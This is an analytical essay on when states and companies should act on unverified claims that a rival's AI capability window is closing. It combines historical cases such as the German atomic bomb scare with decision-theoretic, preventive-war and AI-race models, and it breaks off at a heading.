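# Acting on unverified claims about a rival's AI: closing capability windows and decisions to buy, invest and restrict

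## What is a closing capability window?

A capability window is a period in which a state or company can gain from an advantage or prevent a disadvantage, and after which it expects to lose that chance. People who believe a window is closing tend to rush to buy weapons, invest or restrict a technology, often before anyone has checked what the rival can do. Arguments that a window is closing are now common in artificial intelligence (AI) policy, especially between the United States and China, but the pattern is much older. The best-known example is probably the Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb during the Second World War.

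### The German atomic bomb

In 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, a process that releases enough energy to power a bomb. The following summer the physicist Albert Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, asked for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He thought a nuclear chain reaction was almost certain in the near future, but a bomb was "much less certain" and perhaps too heavy for an aircraft to carry. His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that an institute in Berlin, where the son of a senior German official worked, was repeating American experiments. He made modest requests: a go-between for the government and the physicists, a supply of ore, and money to speed up university research.

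Work on an atomic bomb went slowly at first. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*, findings about uranium and plutonium in 1940 and 1941 then showed that a bomb was feasible, and the US government launched the Manhattan Project in December 1941 to build one. Fear of Germany grew along with confidence in the bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, the US should expect German atomic bombs in 1943, a year before its own were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans had got as far as the Americans.

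That was a reasonable assumption given the evidence at the time. According to HistoryNet, German scientists had made the founding discovery and begun research on uranium two years before the Americans. During the war they also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant for heavy water, an ingredient of one type of reactor, after Allied raids damaged it. The danger of coming second to Hitler was also obvious.

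But by the end of 1942 the Germans had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme, according to *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Allies learned this slowly. British intelligence had reached roughly the right view by the end of 1943, but General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept it as final while contrary possibilities remained. The difficulty is familiar, since failing to find a bomb project is only weak evidence that none exists.

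Firmer proof came in November 1944, when the Alsos Mission, a scientific intelligence team that followed the advancing armies, reached the University of Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, who later called the papers there "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research. The first American test was still eight months away. According to Time, Goudsmit also told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought such weapons "a hundred years away".

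The discovery changed very little. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat describes leaving the project before Christmas 1944 because his reason for working on the bomb had been to deter Hitler from using one, but hardly anyone else left. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no atomic weapons. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" had he known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

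The false belief may also have made the project less cautious. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) write in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the project put development before safety partly because the Americans were uncertain about German progress. They note that an actor who overestimates a rival may put too much into speed.

### Two forms of window

The German bomb project was a rival's advance, and the Allies tried both to match it and to stop it by raiding the heavy-water plant. In the other kind of window, a state or company is ahead, expects its lead to shrink, and wants to use that lead or make it permanent while it can.

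Both forms come from the study of war. In his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera explains why a state in relative decline becomes dangerous. If it expects to fight eventually, it would rather fight now. It also has little reason to settle, since a rival that is growing stronger can later break its promises. And it hurries, cutting negotiations short and leaving no time for warnings, so each side misjudges how far the other will go. Van Evera's examples include Germany facing Russia in 1914, Japan facing the United States in 1941 and the United States facing Iraq in 2003. Of the three mechanisms, haste probably carries over most easily to decisions short of war.

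Van Evera judges that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". His book *Causes of War* develops the same view, using the two World Wars, the Korean War and the Middle East war of 1967 as test cases. This is a good reason to be suspicious of window arguments in general, but it is weaker evidence about any particular one, because the cases are wars. They would not include a state that saw a real window and used it quietly, by building something or striking a bargain.

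Both forms appeared in the American debate about AI in the spring of 2026. Anthropic develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In May, its *2028* (2026) argued from an existing lead. It said that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and that the opportunity might not last long.

Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, software or services to foreign countries or persons. The US government can use these controls to slow Chinese developers because training an AI model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. According to Anthropic, most of the gains in AI over the past decade have come from the computing power that these chips supply ("compute").

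It also wanted to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that distills someone else's model can avoid much of the time and expense of developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so its argument needs support from people with less at stake.

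Four weeks later a Brookings commentary, *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026), described a window of the other form. The danger was that China would pull far ahead and leave the United States "a clear laggard", and the proposed remedy was to attract more of the world's engineers. Anthropic had treated the American lead as an asset to lock in, whereas the Brookings commentary treated a gap of a few months as a dead heat, and its concern was which country was improving faster.

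### What a window argument claims

Any argument of this sort combines a capability claim, that a given actor's AI can or soon will do a given thing, with a timing claim about how long the window will stay open. The timing claim can be wrong even when the capability claim is right, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the other. German physicists, uranium and heavy water were relevant to whether Germany could build a bomb at all, but whether it could do so by 1943 depended on factories, budgets and priorities, and Compton knew nothing about these.

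For AI, the usual evidence of capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. How easily outsiders can run one depends on what the developer has released. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and test the model on their own machines. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the service the company offers. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, compared the closed kind to eating at a restaurant and the open kind to getting the recipe. Outsiders can therefore check a claim about an open-weight model fairly easily, but they may be unable to check one about a model that a rival has not released.

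A benchmark score describes a model on the day of the test. People disagree even about the present gap, which Edelman put at three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks. A claim about timing also needs evidence about how fast each side is gaining chips, money and talent, and what might speed up or interrupt either side's progress.

Advocates often document the capability claim well but give little support for the timing claim. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had traced them through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It then wrote that "the window to act is narrow", but its only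 support for this was that the campaigns were growing in intensity and sophistication. None of this evidence shows whether the window is three months or three years long.

*2028* offers more evidence for its timing claim, though some of it points the other way. Anthropic cites an analysis by which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% of the computing power of its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so on chips alone the American lead seems to be growing. The deadline is based on Chinese companies getting round the export controls, on distillation, and on Anthropic's forecast that AI will transform economies and militaries by about 2028. Much of the urgency depends on that forecast. The Brookings commentary relies on extrapolation instead. It predicts that the United States will be the one eager to prove itself a peer in 2036 if both countries keep up their current rates,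 but ten years is a long time to assume that both rates will hold.

### From claim to decision

First, a source makes a claim about a rival's AI capability. Someone with the power to act then infers how that capability would affect the balance of power or a market, attaches a deadline, and makes a decision. The claim is sometimes checked afterward.

Sources usually have interests as well as knowledge. The refugee physicists who alarmed Washington understood uranium better than anyone in government and had good reason to fear a German success. Compton apparently believed his own warning, which was also a reason to speed up his programme. An AI company that asks for restrictions on its competitors may likewise be well informed and sincere, but it also stands to benefit from them.

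Even if a rival's model can do something remarkable, how much power the rival gains from it is a separate question, which people tend to skip. Writers on AI and war disagree about whether AI could confer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could overpower everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligent system, and the view of others that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The belief that AI could confer a decisive advantage can do harm even if it is false, since states that fear a first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise traces the danger of preventive war to what adversaries believe about a coming American advantage. Making them more confident that the United States would not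 trample them might be enough to prevent such a war.

Outright war over AI still looks unlikely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and that policymakers may dismiss the idea as science fiction. Arguments that a capability window is closing mostly lead to more ordinary decisions to buy, invest or restrict.

One is procurement, the purchase of weapons and military systems. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy on the premise that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Another is investment. Kyle Chan of Brookings, speaking alongside Edelman, cited estimates that American spending on data centres and other computing infrastructure would reach at least a trillion dollars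 in 2027. He attributed this spending to the race among American developers to be first. The third is restriction, in which a government uses export controls, or a company closes accounts, to keep a technology from a rival.

Sometimes the decision comes before the claim used to justify it. Edelman thought that in the United States, talk of a race was largely a rationalisation for policies that officials wanted for other reasons. The same programme opened with recordings of President Trump, who said that the country was leading China "by a lot", and of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who said that it could not afford to lose. Checking a claim will do little to change a decision that came before it.

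### Premature decisions

A decision is premature if someone makes it before a feasible check of the claim behind it, when waiting for the check would have had the higher expected value on the evidence then available. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A decision is therefore not premature if no check is feasible, and it may not be premature if the check is slow and delay could be disastrous.

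An early decision is therefore not premature merely because the claim behind it later proves false. The American decision to build the bomb rested partly on a belief about Germany that turned out to be wrong, but it was probably not premature. In 1942 the Allies had no quick way to find out how far the German programme had got, and they might have lost the war if they had waited and the belief had been right. Einstein's letter is even easier to defend, because he asked for cheap steps that the government could have abandoned. He later regretted the letter on the condition "had I known", but in 1939 he could not have known how the German programme would turn out, and neither could the Germans, who had not yet decided what to do.

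Conversely, a government that restricts a technology because of a rumour has decided prematurely if a month of testing would have settled the matter at little cost, even when the rumour turns out to be true.

The Manhattan Project after Strasbourg is a different case. By then the Allies had investigated Germany's bomb program, and they continued with Japan as the target. Waiting for better information about Germany would not have changed that decision.

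## When is it rational to act before checking?

A decision is premature if waiting for a check has a higher expected value than acting at once. A small model shows what this comparison depends on, and how much the deadline affects it.

### A small decision model

Suppose an official hears that a rival's AI can do something dangerous. The claim is true with probability p. Acting on it gains B if it is true and loses L if it is false. A check takes time T and costs k. If the check confirms the claim and the window is still open, the official can then act.

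The window lasts W on average, and the check takes time T. In the simplest version, an open window has the same chance of closing each week, however long it has been open. The chance that it closes before the result arrives is then q = 1 − exp(−T/W), which is close to zero when T is much shorter than W and close to one when T is much longer.

Acting now is worth pB − (1 − p)L. Waiting is worth p(1 − q)B − k, because the official gets the gain only if the claim is true and the window is still open, and pays for the check in every case. L drops out, since the check exposes a false claim before anyone acts on it. Acting first is therefore better when

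pqB + k > (1 − p)L.

The left side is the gain the official can expect to miss by waiting, plus the cost of the check. The right side is the expected loss from acting on a false claim, which waiting avoids.

If a claim is probably false, with p = 0.3, and B = 100, L = 30 and k = 2, then acting at once is worth 30 − 21 = 9.

| Time for the check (T) | Average window (W) | Chance the window closes first (q) | Value of waiting | Value of acting now |
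|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 39% | about 16 | 9 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 78% | about 5 | 9 |
| 1 month | 4 months | 22% | about 21 | 9 |

The official should wait with a 12-month window but act with a 4-month one, even though only the claim about timing has changed, not the evidence about the rival's AI. The shorter window lowers the probability at which acting first makes sense from about 40% to about 26%. A faster check would make waiting the better choice again, so money may do more good spent on quick ways of testing claims than on thorough ones.

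People do seem to reason this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes exercises in which participants advised the US government after the imagined arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that AGI gave an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This was only a game, but those procedures are where a claim would normally be checked.

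Officials rarely know W. Suppose the official in the example thinks a 12-month and a 4-month window are equally likely. Waiting is then worth about 10 on average, which is still better than acting. The official would have to be about 63% sure of the shorter window for acting before checking to make sense. An adviser who warns that a window is closing therefore needs to say how soon, and with what confidence, for the official to decide.

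### The value of waiting

Economists call the chance to decide later a real option, after the financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy something. If the window never closed, waiting would be worth pB − k = 28, which is 19 more than acting at once. That 19 is the value of keeping the choice open, and a closing window reduces it.

It can therefore be worth paying to keep a window open. In the 4-month case, a temporary measure that kept the window open until the check was finished would make waiting worth 28 minus its cost. Waiting would then be better than acting at once if the measure cost less than 19. The supply of uranium ore that Einstein asked for in 1939 was roughly a measure of this kind.

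The model makes three large simplifying assumptions: the check is always right, the rival either has the capability or does not, and the rival does not react. The first has a limited effect here. If the check gave the wrong answer one time in five, whether or not the rival had the capability, the value of waiting with a 12-month window would fall from 16 to about 10, still slightly better than acting. The second matters more, because capabilities come in degrees. A rival whose AI can do half of what people fear may call for a smaller response, which the model does not include as an option.

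Whether to check first also depends on how the window closes. If the official knew that it would close on a fixed date seven months away, a six-month check would cost only the money spent on it, because the official would lose nothing by waiting. A definite deadline is therefore often a better reason to check than a vague one, as long as the check can be finished in time.

### What a mistake costs

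Buying, investing and restricting differ most in L. A government that buys a weapon against a threat that turns out not to exist loses the price, minus what it saves by cancelling later deliveries and the value of any other use it finds for the weapon. A company that builds a data centre because a rival seems about to catch up still owns a data centre if the rival is far behind. Its loss depends on what other customers will pay for the computing power, which could be a lot in a boom and very little in a slump, especially if many companies built because of the same claim and all want to sell at once.

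The effects of a restriction may last long after a government lifts it, even though restrictions look easier to reverse than purchases or investments. Foreign customers find other suppliers, and the rival has a reason to build its own industry, which will remain after the restriction ends. A company that asks for limits on its competitors also bears little of the loss and gets part of the benefit, so it will tend to favour acting earlier than the public interest would justify.

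In the worked example, acting before checking is better if L is below about 20 with a 12-month window, or below about 36 with a 4-month window. A government could therefore sensibly respond to the same claim by making a small purchase and holding off on a broad restriction.

Partial reversibility changes the comparison further, because the official can act and start the check on the same day. Suppose that reversing the decision after a negative result recovers half of the loss. Acting is then worth 30 − 10.5 − 2 = 17.5, slightly more than the 16 from waiting, even with a 12-month window. Acting without the check would be worth only 9, so a check can be worthwhile even after the decision is made.

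The case for acting before checking depends on somebody reversing the decision if the claim proves false, and reversing it is difficult. Once a programme has staff, contracts and a budget, people easily find new reasons to continue it, as they did with the Manhattan Project after documents found in Strasbourg in late 1944 indicated that Germany had no atomic bomb.

### When the rival reacts

For a restriction, much of L is the rival's reaction, which the model has so far left out. That reaction can also reduce B, because if a rival responds to an export control by making its own chips, the control achieves less even when the claim behind it was true. Suppose this cuts B from 100 to 60. Acting is then worth 18 − 21 = −3, while waiting is worth about 2 with the 4-month window, so the short window no longer justifies acting.

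The most developed thinking about rivals who react comes from the study of preventive war. Van Evera distinguishes preventive attacks from preemptive ones. A state attacks preemptively when it expects the other side to strike soon and wants the advantage of going first, and both sides may feel this pressure. Only the declining state feels pressure to attack preventively, since the rising one wants to delay the conflict. Better warning eases preemptive pressure by making a surprise attack less frightening, but it does not address a coming shift in power.

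#### Why the two sides cannot simply strike a deal

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there is usually some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a theory of war has to explain why the two sides fail to reach such an agreement, and that the lack of a world government to stop them from fighting does not explain this by itself. Two of his explanations are private information, which states have reasons to misrepresent, and the commitment problem, in which each side might accept a deal but neither can bind itself to keep it.

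In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power are the mechanism behind several kinds of commitment problem, including preventive war. An example with invented numbers shows why both size and speed matter. Two states are dividing territory that yields 100 a year for two years. War destroys a fifth of the total value, leaving 160 for the winner. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning today, so war now is worth 0.7 × 160 = 112 to it.

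Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 30% by the second year. The rising state can offer it everything in the first year, worth 100. In the second year the declining state can get only 0.3 × 80 = 24, the value of fighting then. The total of 124 is more than the 112 it expects from attacking in the first year, so the two can settle. If its chance will instead fall to 10%, the second-year share drops to 8 and the best available offer is 108, so the declining state attacks.

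The rising state would badly want to avoid the war, because it expects only 48 from fighting and would have kept 92 in peace. It would promise a second-year share of 20, which would leave both sides better off than fighting, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was strong. Powell makes the general point that the temporarily strong side foresees this and locks in what it can while it has the chance. Anthropic's case for locking in an American lead over China has a similar structure, though it doesn't involve a war.

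Both states in the example know everything relevant, so no check could have prevented the war. Verification can correct a false belief that a rival is about to become much stronger, but if the belief is true, confirming it may make early action more likely. Powell cites Britain in the 1930s. The British made a series of concessions while they were unsure of Hitler's aims, and war came nearer as they grew more confident that they faced someone they were unwilling to satisfy.

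Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro narrowed the argument in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Many large shifts in power come from a deliberate decision, such as starting a weapons programme, and a rival that can see the decision can deter it by threatening to attack. They argue that the danger comes from programmes that might stay hidden. A state may then attack on suspicion, even if its rival has no programme. They apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the decision model, a reliable check both exposes false claims and discourages rivals from developing the claimed capabilities.

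#### Waiting until the last moment

A state prepared to attack has a reason to wait, since a rival's programme may stall by itself. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled a state that can see another's nuclear programme only imperfectly. If the two reach no deal, the observer attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. It sometimes misses how fast the programme is advancing and is surprised by the bomb, and sometimes attacks because of progress that never happened.

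An observer may be certain that a rival's programme exists and still do nothing, because they estimate that it is far from completion. This is real-option reasoning that depends mainly on the claim about timing. Bas and Coe found that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explained most of the historical dealings between states seeking the bomb and states that might have attacked them.

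They also found that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that an observer who trusts its monitoring can let a programme run longer, which makes starting one less dangerous. This result doesn't settle whether seeing a rival's capability calms a race more generally, but it is a reason not to assume that it must.

#### Do states jump?

Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) asks whether states attack while they hold a temporary military advantage. States often hold back. As the United States' nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union shrank in the 1950s, Van Evera reports, a presidential study group argued in 1953 that time was working against the country. It proposed a strategy that it admitted carried "a substantial risk of general war", but no general war followed. The United States also did not attack China's nuclear programme before China's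 first test in 1964, although American officials had considered it.

Van Evera's evidence shows how windows lead to war better than it shows how often they do. He did not test the most direct prediction, that wars are more common where windows are larger, because collecting the data would have taken a massive effort. Instead he studied three cases, and he chose two of them partly because their windows were, or seemed, very large.

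In 1755 Britain and France were close to settling a dispute over the Ohio Valley that had grown largely out of false intelligence. French leaders were beginning to discover the mistake when France sent troops to America on warships with most of their guns removed. Britain took the brief opportunity to attack the fleet, and the talks ended. Had Britain waited a few more weeks, both sides might have discovered that the claims they had relied on were false.

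In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, waiting gave policymakers time to think of a better action as well as to test a claim. Most American policymakers favoured an air attack on the Soviet missiles in Cuba for the first three days, and the consensus moved away from one only on the fourth and fifth. The naval quarantine that President Kennedy eventually chose was first proposed on the fourth day. The decision model leaves out this benefit of waiting, so it probably understates the value of a short delay.

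Japan's decision for war in 1941 suggests that a state needs to check whether acting would help, as well as whether its window is closing. Much of Japan's window was real. It had a brief naval advantage in the Pacific that American shipbuilding would soon erase, and under the American embargo its oil would run out within two years. But Japan's leaders misjudged what war would gain. According to Van Evera, the top policymaking group never seriously discussed whether Japan could win.

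### Could advanced AI provoke a preventive attack?

Some proposals for governing advanced AI depend on the threat of preventive action. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang have proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises it as a system in which any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face sabotage by its rivals.

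A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further. Its drafters expect that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligent AI would accept limited military action against a rogue project, including narrowly targeted airstrikes, if diplomacy had failed. They also call for a review of each action to prevent abuse. Both schemes require someone to judge how capable a project is and when it has become dangerous enough to attack. A state that got either judgment wrong could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favor of a combination of restraint, assurance and resilience.

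There are good reasons to doubt that a government would attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless.

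In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not give its owner a reliable way to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces in a single strike. Nobody could test such a strike realistically in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear peer. If Fearon is right, a state that fell behind in AI would still have its nuclear deterrent, and so would have much less reason to attack.

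People who fear preventive attack and people who dismiss it may agree about the evidence on a rival's progress and differ mainly over what that progress would allow the rival to do. In the decision model, suppose that attacking on a false claim would do 1,000 units of harm, because it might start a nuclear war, and that attacking on a true one would bring 100 units of benefit. Even at the last moment before the window closed, an attack would make sense only if the claim were at least 91% likely to be true. But if the benefit were also 1,000 units, because a rival's success would mean subjugation, a probability of 50% would be enough. Both thresholds leave out the retaliation that the attacker would suffer whether or not the claim was true.

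Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, two other contributors to the collection, warn that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack. States sometimes take great risks even against nuclear-armed rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. It considers an attack more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. It adds that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

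Estimating how close a rival's AI project is to completion would be harder than it was for nuclear programmes. Planes and missiles can be counted, but measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. An observer that waited until a breakthrough seemed imminent, as in the model by Bas and Coe, would have little idea when that was, so it might wait too long or attack a project that was years from success.

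Burdette and Demelash also found that a preventive war would be more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A retitled version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general. The leader may therefore be more dangerous than the state that is behind, which gets most of the attention in discussions of preventive war. This is consistent with a state attacking to lock in its gains. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked, so it would be more certain of what a rival stood to acquire, and it might think itself strong enough to attack with acceptable losses.

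One response is to make waiting less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over winning the race, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. In the decision model, these measures reduce one part of B, the harm that acting early would prevent. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough could more safely wait for better evidence that one was coming.

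## Does seeing a rival's capability calm a race?

In most formal models of technology races, seeing how far a rival has got makes a government or company less reckless only in some cases. A leader that sees its rival is far behind becomes more careful, but two rivals that see they are close may take more risks than they would if they couldn't see each other's progress.

The rivals in these models decide how much safety to give up for speed, rather than whether to attack, as in the study of preventive war. The danger is an accident that hurts everyone.

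### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

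They then looked for the equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own level of safety alone. They did this under three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
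|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), skill matters a lot (μ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but it isn't much use as a policy because a developer can hardly avoid learning about its own models. The practical choice is between secrecy and disclosure, and which of them is safer differs between the rows.

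When capabilities are secret, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong team also takes risks if another is close behind. If skill matters a lot, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so disclosure does more harm than good. Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information", but noted that public information can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

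### Adding luck

The team with the highest score always wins that race, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed it. In their model two states compete for a dangerous new military technology. A state with capability x that chooses safety s has performance k = x − s, and its chance of beating its rival is

exp(m·k) / (exp(m·k) + exp(m·k′)),

where k′ is the rival's performance. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. The cost of losing to a rival whose technology works is η, which does the same job as enmity in the earlier model.

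When m is very large, the state with the higher performance is certain to win. Suppose both capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/η, and the leader sets its safety at that level, or at 1 if its lead is larger than η.

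If each state knows only its own capability, the leader sets its safety at x/(1 + η), however close its rival is. Take a leader with a capability of 1.2 and a cost of losing of 0.9:

| Rival's capability | Leader's advantage | Risk of disaster if capabilities are secret | Risk of disaster if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 0.09 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.39 | 0.81 | 37% | 10% |

Disclosure makes a race much more dangerous when rivals are close and much safer when one is far ahead. Whether it helps on average depends on how often rivals are close and how recklessly they behave when they are.

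Decisiveness (m) affects the second of these. When m is low, luck plays a large part, so a leader with a close rival can't secure victory by giving up a little more safety. It therefore gives up less, and its rival has less to match. Close rivals quickly become more careful as m falls. Under secrecy, states adjust more slowly, because the winner is usually well ahead and a small fall in m barely changes who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore found that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In their simulations, with a cost of losing of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public information was safer until m reached about 6.

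The risk also depends on who can cause an accident. If tests by the state that loses the race can also cause a disaster, each state benefits less from its own caution and cuts safety further, whatever it knows about its rival. AI may be closer to this case, since developers that are behind also train and run powerful models.

#### When the belief is false

Public information in these models is always true, but a leader could also act on a false claim. If the leader in the table believes that its rival has a capability of 1.11 when the true figure is 0.39, it will choose the safety level for a close race, 10%, instead of the 90% that its real lead would allow. A check that corrected the mistake would cut the risk of disaster from 90% to 10%.

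But the same check would raise the risk if the rival really was close and the leader had thought it was far behind. The models therefore support checking claims that a rival has nearly caught up, provided that such claims are often exaggerated. Establishing whether they are requires evidence that no model can provide.

Beliefs about decisiveness matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development and rises as researchers learn which steps will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries kept publishing important results. By 1942, with the Manhattan Project under way, the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb, and they spent far more to speed up the work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar formula for the chance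 of winning, in which greater uncertainty about the technology makes a given lead worth less. It argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Decisiveness is hard to measure, and it is unclear in the case of AI. Companies are mostly improving methods they already understand, which suggests that a small lead could be reliable. But nobody knows which improvement, if any, would make the race worth winning. Someone who says the next few months will decide everything is making a claim about decisiveness as well as timing, and others who believe it have more reason to cut safety.

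The historical support is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 as a public demonstration by a close rival. The launch led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed American satellite project, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built nuclear weapons without prompting its rivals to build their own. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and South Africa's rivals may have had other reasons not to start a race.

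### Seeing a rival stop

A company that wants to slow down needs to know both how capable its rival is now and what the rival will do next. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that advance at the same speed, each until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, they risk a disaster that would end both their profits.

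If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point a firm would no longer want to continue even if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there can count on its rival to see this and stop too.

That reasoning is weaker if the rival takes time to notice that a firm has stopped. Until it notices, the rival keeps gaining ground and the risk of disaster continues, and both of these harm the firm that stopped. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, although there are also equilibria in which they stop. In one worked example, the racing equilibrium exists only if the average delay is longer than 15 periods, whereas a continuing race would end in disaster after one period on average. Slow detection is therefore a fairly weak reason to keep racing in this example, as long as each firm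 is sure that the other is rational.

Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next supposed that each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. In the same example, if each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational, the outcome depends on the speed of detection in a surprising way:

| Average delay in noticing a stop | What two rational firms do in equilibrium |
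|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 periods | Either both stop at once or both race for ever |
| About 0.6 to 2.3 periods | Both race for ever |
| Less than about 0.6 periods | Racing for ever is no longer certain, because stopping first can pay |

Suppose the firms have agreed to stop on a certain day. Each is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for proof is dangerous because the race goes on for a long time before the proof arrives. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm prefers to wait, and the agreement collapses. A firm will stop first only when news is faster still, because it then gains enough from its rival's quick response.

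The numbers are illustrative, so a regulator can't use them to decide how fast detection has to be. But the example shows that when trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse, and a larger one might be needed to help. When there is very little trust, no monitoring in the example is fast enough to help.

#### Hidden progress

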